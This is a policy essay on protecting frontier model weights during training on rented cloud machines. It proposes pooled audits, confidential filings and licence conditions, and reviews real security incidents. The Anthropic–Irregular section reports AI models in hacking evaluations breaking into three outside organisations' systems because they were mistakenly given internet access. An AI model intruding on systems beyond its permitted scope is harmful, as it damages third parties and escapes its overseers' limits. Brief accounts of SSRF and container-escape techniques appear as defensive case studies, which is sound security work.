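There are few frontier developers and they all compete, so the pool would often be small and its members suspicious of each other. Rivals could learn from a developer's questions which chips it uses or how it stores checkpoints. An independent team could handle this by giving all the customers a common report on the gates, guards and management plane, and giving each developer a private section on its own data hall.

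A pooled audit is misleading if the applicant presents the common report as complete. The pool's members will have agreed to audit the controls they share, so the report is likely to omit one developer's unusual configuration. The audit team should also send its report directly to the reviewer, because a developer in a hurry to start training might leave out unfavorable findings.

### Confidential filing, as with drug ingredients

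Sometimes the evidence exists but the host won't show it to the developer, especially when the two are rivals. American drug regulation has a practical answer. A company that wants to sell a medicine often buys the active ingredient from a supplier that keeps its manufacturing process secret. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to know the process, but the applicant doesn't. The supplier can use a *drug master file*:

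1. The supplier sends the secret details straight to the FDA.
2. It also sends the FDA a letter of authorisation, which names the applicant and identifies the information the applicant may refer to.
3. The applicant receives a copy of the letter and includes it in its own application.
4. The FDA reads the file when it reviews an application that refers to it. It never approves or rejects the file itself.
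5. If the FDA finds a problem, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the applicant only that the file has a deficiency.
6. The supplier must notify the companies it has authorised before it changes the information, so that they can amend their applications.

A host could do the same with a licensing body. In a hypothetical example, the host files its guard schedules, the procedure for approving firmware and the names of everyone who can use the management plane. It then authorises one developer to refer to the parts about Hall A. The reviewer finds that nobody guards the loading dock after 10 p.m. and writes to the host about it. The developer learns only that its application can't proceed until the host fixes a problem with site security.

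Like a host certificate, the file would let the host keep its secrets from its customers, and several developers could rely on the same file. But because nobody approves the file in advance, its existence doesn't show that the host's security is adequate. A host that advertised its file number as a mark of quality would be misleading its customers.

The developer may be frustrated at having to wait for repairs it cannot see. The reviewer should at least tell it which tasks in the responsibility matrix have a problem and how serious the problem is. The developer might then be able to protect the weights in another way or use a different host.

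A master file is the supplier's own account of itself, and the FDA also inspects factories. In 2000 the FDA stopped accepting master files that described manufacturing sites because it did not need them for inspections or reviews. A host's file would consist largely of that kind of description, so it would be worth little without an inspection. The licensing body would also hold the security plans of many data centres, which would make its files an obvious target for spies.

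The notice rule would need an exception for urgent firmware repairs, like the airports' faster route for unexpected changes.

### An application with 40 controls

In a hypothetical application, a developer plans a 90-day run on a host's bare-metal machines and lists 40 controls. The developer owns 14 of them, inherits 16 from the host and shares 10 with it, so 26 depend on the host in some way.

The host's reports cover 12 of the 16 inherited controls, so the applicant could truthfully write that it has evidence for 75% of them. But when the reviewer checks the sites, the evidence for 3 of the 12 comes only from another region, which leaves 9, or 56%. The applicant documents both the host's part and its own for 6 of the shared controls.

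| Controls | Total | Usable evidence | No usable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Shared | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All that depend on the host | 26 | 15 | 11 |

A missing document doesn't mean a control has failed. Suppose each of the 11 controls has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is 0.9<sup>11</sup>, or about 31%, so at least one is probably failing. The reviewer should assess how much harm that failure could do, which depends on what else would stop a thief.

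| Control | What is missing | What protects the weights if the control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on administrators in the management plane | Any report | Nothing, on these machines |
| Restoring firmware between customers | Any report | The developer's own check before loading weights |
| Vetting of guards | Any report, because the host's auditor left out the guard company | Cage locks, cameras and encrypted drives |
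| Security training for the host's office staff | Any report | Several other controls |
| Identity checks at the gate | Evidence from the right region | Cage locks and cameras |
| Escorts for visitors | Evidence from the right region | Cage locks and cameras |
| Storage of camera recordings | Evidence from the right region | Door records |
| Checkpoint encryption keys | The developer's list of who may use them | Nothing, once someone has an encrypted checkpoint |
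| Destruction of failed drives | The developer's inventory | Encryption, if the keys are safe |
| Limit on outbound traffic | The host's proof of the setting | Alerts about large transfers |
| Joint practice for a suspected theft | The developer's record of the last one | Nothing directly, but it affects how fast the companies respond |

The gaps also affect one another. A missing drive does little harm if the encryption keys are safe, but the application contains no usable evidence about the keys either. Cameras are a weaker backup for the gate checks if nobody knows whether the host keeps the recordings.

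Suppose the developer fills every gap except the ones about administrators and keys. It would have usable evidence for 24 of the 26 controls, or 92%, but one dishonest administrator might still be able to copy the weights. If the developer filled only those two gaps, the figure would be 65%, but the run would probably be much safer. A licensing body that set a pass mark of, say, 90% would approve the first version and reject the safer one. The pass mark would also encourage applicants to raise their scores by splitting easy controls into several rows.

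### What the reviewer can do about a gap

The easiest response is to ask again. The host may have a report for the right region that the developer never requested, and the developer may have an inventory that it did not attach. If the documents don't exist, one visit to the building could fill several gaps at once. In this example, an inspector could test the gate, the escorts and the camera recordings in a day, watch a technician restore a machine's firmware, and check the traffic limit setting.

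The developer could also make the missing evidence unnecessary. It could move its keys to a system that only two named employees can use, which would be easier to verify. It could require confidential computing on every machine. It could also move the run to the region that the host's reports cover, although the reviewer would have to check that the same chips and services were available there.

Some gaps can stay open for a while. The weights are worth little early in a training run that starts from random values, so the reviewer might allow the companies two weeks to practise their response to a theft. The firmware gap can't wait, because code that an earlier customer planted would still be there when the weights became valuable. Few gaps can stay open if the developer is building on an earlier model, since the weights are then worth stealing on the first day.

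The reviewer can also accept a gap, with the reason in writing. For example, a lack of security training for the host's office staff may be acceptable if they cannot enter the halls or log in to the machines. The reviewer should not accept the gap about administrators in this way. If the host won't provide a report, admit an inspector or file its procedures confidentially, and the developer has no technical substitute, the reviewer should refuse to let the run start there, even if the other 39 controls are fully met.

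## How divided security fails, and the licence conditions that address it

A reviewer approves a run using evidence gathered before it starts. Over the next 90 days, the host installs firmware and hires technicians, the developer gives more people and AI agents access to checkpoints, and either company may notice something the other needs to know. A licence therefore needs conditions that apply until the host has wiped its last copy of the weights.

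Five real incidents help show what the licence conditions should be. In each one, security depended on more than one organisation, though none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. In four of the five, a customer or an outsider noticed the problem first.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email that Microsoft stored for its customers. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the commerce secretary.

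When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could sign their own tokens. The key belonged to the system for personal accounts and should not have worked for government mailboxes, but a flaw in the software Microsoft used to check tokens allowed it to. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could open essentially any mailbox on the service.

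Microsoft was responsible for everything that failed. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but its staff replaced these keys by hand and stopped altogether that year after the process caused a large outage. Microsoft had no alarm for keys that were too old, and its customers had no way to check.

The State Department noticed the break-in because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time a program opened items in a mailbox. The department's security staff had written a rule that compared this activity with normal use. The rule had raised false alarms before, but when it raised an alarm in June, the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen ordinary passwords or devices, and it took ten days to discover the forged tokens.

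The Commerce Department did not have that licence. Microsoft turned on the extra logging after warning the department on June 23, but could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. Its first reports dated the intrusion to June 21, and other records later showed access on June 6.

Microsoft's own records were also incomplete. Nine months after the discovery, it still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

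In a rented training run, the closest equivalent is a credential that controls the host's storage or management plane. A developer could run its half of every control perfectly and still lose its weights to someone holding that credential. With access to the host's logs, the developer might notice the theft, but only if logging started before it happened.

### Capital One and a disputed default

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, stole data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from servers that the bank Capital One rented from Amazon. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, which let outside commands through to the servers behind it.

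Thompson probably used server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to make a request on their behalf. Amazon's machines can get temporary credentials from a local "metadata service", which responds only to requests from the machine itself. A forged request appears to come from that machine, so the outsider can obtain the credentials. These give access to whatever the customer has allowed the machine to reach.

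Amazon and two US senators disagreed about how much of this was Amazon's fault. Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, they argued that Google had included mandatory protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that Amazon had known about the weakness since at least mid-2018. They concluded in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. Amazon's security chief replied that the main causes were the bank's firewall and the overly broad permissions the bank had set. Amazon added that someone with that much access could have used other methods.

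Both arguments are partly right. The bank's mistakes let Thompson in and gave the credentials she obtained too much access, while Amazon's default setting made those credentials easier to get.

Amazon released a safer version of the metadata service later in 2019. It requires software to first ask for a session token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. But AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* described the old version as "fully secure", and Amazon left both versions on by default. Amazon did not announce until 2023 that new machine types would support only the safer version by default (InfoQ, 2023), and customers could still turn the old one back on.

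Capital One could see its own firewall settings and alerts, but its regulator later found that it had not handled the alerts effectively. Amazon was in a better position to see the same mistake across many customers. According to the Department of Justice, Thompson had written a scanner to find misconfigured firewalls. Amazon could have looked for them in much the same way, and SecureWorld reported that it promised to do so after the theft. Capital One learned of the theft only when a GitHub user to whom Thompson had described it alerted the bank on July 17. The bank confirmed the intrusion two days later.

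A duty on the host to warn its customers about weaknesses it can see would have helped here, as would a shared list of default settings showing who chose each one. A responsibility matrix can correctly assign "firewall" to the developer but omit a host default setting that makes a firewall mistake much more damaging.

### Logins without a second step at Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 thieves logged in to many of its customers' accounts with stolen passwords and copied their data. Mandiant, a security firm that helped investigate, said it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. Mandiant found no evidence that the thieves had got in through Snowflake's own systems.

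Customers were responsible for their passwords and for switching on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The accounts the thieves used did not have it switched on. Malware had collected the passwords from users' computers, in some cases as early as 2020, and nobody had changed them since. Each customer could look up logins to its own account, but Snowflake could compare logins across all its customers, which would have made a pattern easier to spot. Mandiant first found the campaign through stolen records that it traced to a Snowflake customer.

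Snowflake divided duties clearly, but its product let customers neglect theirs. It later made the second login step the default for new accounts. A licence could require that step for every account that can reach a checkpoint, and require the host to refuse logins without it. The old passwords also show why a developer should close every account when a run ends, since an engineer's forgotten login to a rented cluster could still work years later.

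### A container flaw on shared AI machines

In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw, which it called NVIDIAScape, in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Containers let several programs share one operating system while staying separate, and the toolkit lets those programs use NVIDIA's accelerators. Part of the toolkit ran with full administrative power but accepted settings from the customer's container. A customer could write a three-line file that used one of those settings to make the toolkit load the customer's own code, and so take control of the whole machine. If several customers shared the machine, this could expose the others' data and models.

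Wiz's researchers found the flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit and presented it as a research result rather than as evidence of a theft. NVIDIA had to fix the toolkit, and the host had to install the fix. A customer of a managed AI service didn't have to do anything, and typically couldn't see which version the host was running. The host could see the version but had no reason to think it was dangerous before the disclosure.

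A run on dedicated machines is less exposed to this kind of attack because no other customer's containers are there. But on bare metal the developer usually installs the toolkit, and so becomes responsible for updating it. An applicant that copied its matrix from a managed service would wrongly assign that task to the host.

A related problem, described by the Cyber Safety Review Board, is that cloud companies don't always publish flaws they can repair without any action by the customer, so some customers never learn that they were exposed. A licence should require the host to tell the developer about such a flaw even after repairing it, because the developer may need to check whether anyone exploited it during the run.

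### Anthropic and Irregular

The July 2026 incidents involved a developer, Anthropic, and a company that tests its models, Irregular, rather than a cloud host. Irregular had built environments in which Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and neither company knew of the mismatch. As a result, models broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

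Both companies could have found the open connection by testing it or reading the network logs. Anthropic discovered it only when it reviewed its own records, after OpenAI disclosed a different incident on July 21. It began the review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

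Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed some. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found more records, which revealed a fourth incident from January. The misunderstanding had therefore lasted about six months. Preparing records for another party exposed the gap, which is a good argument for sending logs to one routinely.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before every test, monitor runs live, and end any run that goes outside its limits. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place, and so lost several weeks of testing.

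A training run has many settings that each company might assume the other has checked, such as the limit on outbound traffic. Anthropic and Irregular needed one named company to have the task of trying to reach the internet from the machine and recording the result, so a matrix entry of "both" would not have helped them.

### Conditions for a 90-day run

These conditions are a proposal, and the deadlines are invented. Banks already put some similar terms in their contracts under DORA, but here the developer and the cloud host would each owe the duties to the licensing body as well as to each other.

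| Condition | Developer's duty | Host's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record every checkpoint read and download, and share the entries that concern the host's site | Record entry to the halls, administrator logins and every read of the developer's storage, and send copies within an hour |
| Changes | Announce any new group of people or AI agents with access to checkpoints | Announce new firmware, administrators and subcontractors seven days ahead, or within 24 hours of an urgent repair |
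| Warnings | Report a suspected intrusion or fault within 24 hours | Do the same, and report weaknesses it can see in the developer's settings |
| Halting | Keep one named person on duty who can stop the run | Keep one named person on duty who can cut outbound traffic |
| Moving | Get the new site approved before any checkpoint arrives | Keep the old site's controls working until deletion is complete |
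| Deletion | Destroy the encryption keys and close all accounts | Wipe or destroy every listed drive and report its serial number |

### Logs for both companies

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers those logs at no extra charge. It suggested keeping the logs for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

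The longer period suits model weights better, because a stolen model may not appear anywhere until long after the run. Short periods can be useless even during a run. If the host kept logs for only 30 days and the developer discovered a theft on day 90, the records of the first 60 days would be gone.

Storing the logs costs very little. If 2,500 machines each save their part of a checkpoint every hour for 90 days, and each save creates a one-kilobyte log entry, the 5.4 million entries take up 5.4 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of one copy of the hypothetical trillion-weight model. Employing staff who can interpret the entries costs more. The State Department wrote its rule after three years of experience with unusual mailbox access, and the Board heard that few organisations studied that log in detail. On a shared site, the host also has to remove other customers' information before sending its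 logs.

If the host numbers its log entries and sends them to the developer continuously, a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbers, which is the simplest sign of a breach. An event that the host never recorded is harder to detect, so the developer should sometimes test the log, for example by reading a checkpoint from an unusual account without warning and seeing whether the entry arrives. To test whether the host records its own staff's access, an inspector could watch an administrator log in and then look for the entry in the developer's copy.

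### Notice of changes

A company that takes on new staff can let in an attacker who has already compromised their devices. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of its engineers a login to the Microsoft corporate network. Microsoft believes that the group that later had the signing key had already compromised the engineer's device, and in 2021 the group used it to get into the network. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is linked to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. A host that buys another company during a run should announce the purchase before the new staff get access to anything that could reach the weights.

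Companies should also have to give notice when they suspend a control. Microsoft may have had a good reason to stop replacing keys after the outage, but the old key still worked more than two years later. A licence could require every suspension to have someone responsible for it, an end date and a temporary substitute for the control. When the date passes, the company would have to restore the control or ask the reviewer for more time.

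Too many notices would make this condition useless. If ten machines failed each day, a host that announced every replacement would send 900 notices in 90 days, and the developer would soon stop reading them. The companies should agree beforehand which changes are routine, such as replacing a part with the same model and firmware, and the host should announce only the others. The seven-day wait also delays improvements that are useful but not urgent.

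The developer can check for unannounced firmware by comparing remote attestation reports with the notices it has received. It can check for unapproved staff and subcontractors by comparing the names in the door records with the approved list. A host that keeps both records could alter both, so an inspector should occasionally check badges at the site.

### Warning each other about faults

Companies often don't report a problem until they understand it. Microsoft was reluctant to share information with CISA until it was more certain of the cause. A developer usually can't wait that long, because a thief with a fast connection could copy the whole model within hours.

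Early warnings are also more likely to be wrong. In Britain, government investigators spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft's first advice suggested that the hackers were stealing tokens from them. The Board said that cloud companies should state what they know and what they don't know, and correct mistakes promptly. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post giving a probable explanation for the theft of the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024.

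A warning must also reach someone who will believe it. Some of Microsoft's customers mistook its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his looked fraudulent, though he did change his password. The developer and host should exchange the names and telephone numbers of people on duty and test the numbers before the run.

The main drawback of this condition is false alarms. Lawyers may also object, because a warning can become evidence in a later dispute about blame. The licensing body could reduce that concern by treating a prompt warning as a reason for a lower penalty. Contracts and privacy law may limit what a host can say about its other customers, but the host can usually describe a flaw without naming them.

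A breach will often show only afterwards, when the reviewer compares when one company first recorded a problem with when the other heard about it. The reviewer shouldn't wait for a real incident to make that comparison. It could place a harmless test fault on a machine, telling only one person at the host, and time how long the warning takes to reach the other company.

### One person who can halt the run

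The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) warns that incident response often stalls when several companies are involved, because nobody has clear authority over it. Anthropic could stop its own cyber tests on the day it found the first worrying records. But when a developer trains a model on rented computers, the developer controls the training job and the host controls the network, so each might wait for the other to act.

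One named person at the developer, with a deputy for every shift, should make the final decision and be allowed to act without first reaching the chief executive. The host's named person should be able to cut outbound traffic immediately, because this may stop a theft without interrupting training. A host that competes with the developer could misuse wider powers, so it should not be able to stop the training job, and it should have to explain each cut to the reviewer within an hour.

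Engineers normally save a checkpoint before they stop a run, but if the suspected thief can read the storage, saving would create a new copy for the thief to take. The plan should specify when the decision-maker may stop a run without saving and lose up to an hour of work.

At Anthropic's original SpaceX price, a one-day halt wastes about $41 million in rent. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and the halt would certainly prevent it, halting is worthwhile for the developer when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 2%. If the theft would also cause $18 billion of harm to other people, halting is worthwhile for society when that chance exceeds about 0.2%. The developer's decision-maker might therefore have good business reasons to ignore an alarm that the public would want acted on. The reviewer therefore also needs the power to halt the run, and the developer should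 need the reviewer's consent to restart after a serious alarm.

If the companies practise a halt before the run, the logs will show the time from the alarm to the last outbound packet. A company that has named someone to carry out the halt but hasn't prepared them to do it will probably fail that test, for example because the person lacks the right account.

### A fresh review before moving to another host

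The OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020 for not properly assessing the risks before moving important systems to the cloud, and for being slow to correct the problems. The OCC's order, whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied, dates the failure to assess risks to around 2015, four years before the theft. The OCC later released the bank from the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

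A developer that changes host partway through a run makes a similar move under more time pressure. The same settings may have a different effect on the new host. If the senators' account is right, a customer that moved a system from Google to Amazon in 2018 would have lost a mandatory protection against SSRF without changing its firewall. The fresh review should therefore compare the two hosts' defaults, divide the tasks again and test the actual machines.

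The cost depends mostly on when the review happens. If the developer rents both sites for two weeks while the reviewer examines the new one, the extra rent could be as much as the cost of a two-week stop, about $575 million. If the reviewer has already approved a reserve site, a two-day check of the machines would cost about $82 million. Keeping a reserve site available also costs money, and a host may not hold scarce chips for a customer that will probably never use them.

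An unapproved move should be fairly easy to detect if the developer's key service releases keys only to machines on a list that the reviewer also holds. Machines at a new site would have to be on the list before they could read a checkpoint. A developer could evade this by copying the weights unencrypted, but a transfer of 2 terabytes should then show up in the old host's traffic records.

### Proof of deletion

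Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone, but a host can show that it wiped every drive on an agreed list, and the developer can destroy the keys to everything it encrypted. A licence should require both, because destroying the keys makes encrypted copies unreadable even on drives left off the list, and wiping removes checkpoints that somebody saved to the listed drives without encryption. NIST's guidelines on wiping storage, SP 800-88, accept destroying the keys as a method only if the data was encrypted from the start.

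Drives are cheap compared with accelerators. If the developer kept every hourly checkpoint, the hypothetical run would fill roughly 144 drives of 30 terabytes each. Overwriting one drive at 250 megabytes per second takes about 33 hours, and the host can overwrite them all at the same time. Shredding them instead would cost $144,000 at an assumed $1,000 per drive, or about five minutes of rent. The developer's biggest risk is destroying a key too early, so it should first confirm that the final checkpoint opens correctly at its new location.

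The deletion list should also include accelerator memory, backup systems, the machines that moved files in and out, and any drives that failed during the run. Accounts and credentials belong on it too, as Microsoft's old key and the Snowflake passwords show.

The reviewer can look for a breach by comparing serial numbers, as it would for failed drives. It can also try to read a few of the wiped drives and try to log in with accounts that the developer says it has closed. If a drive is missing, the developer should treat the weights on it as stolen unless it can show that the drive was encrypted and that nobody else had the key.
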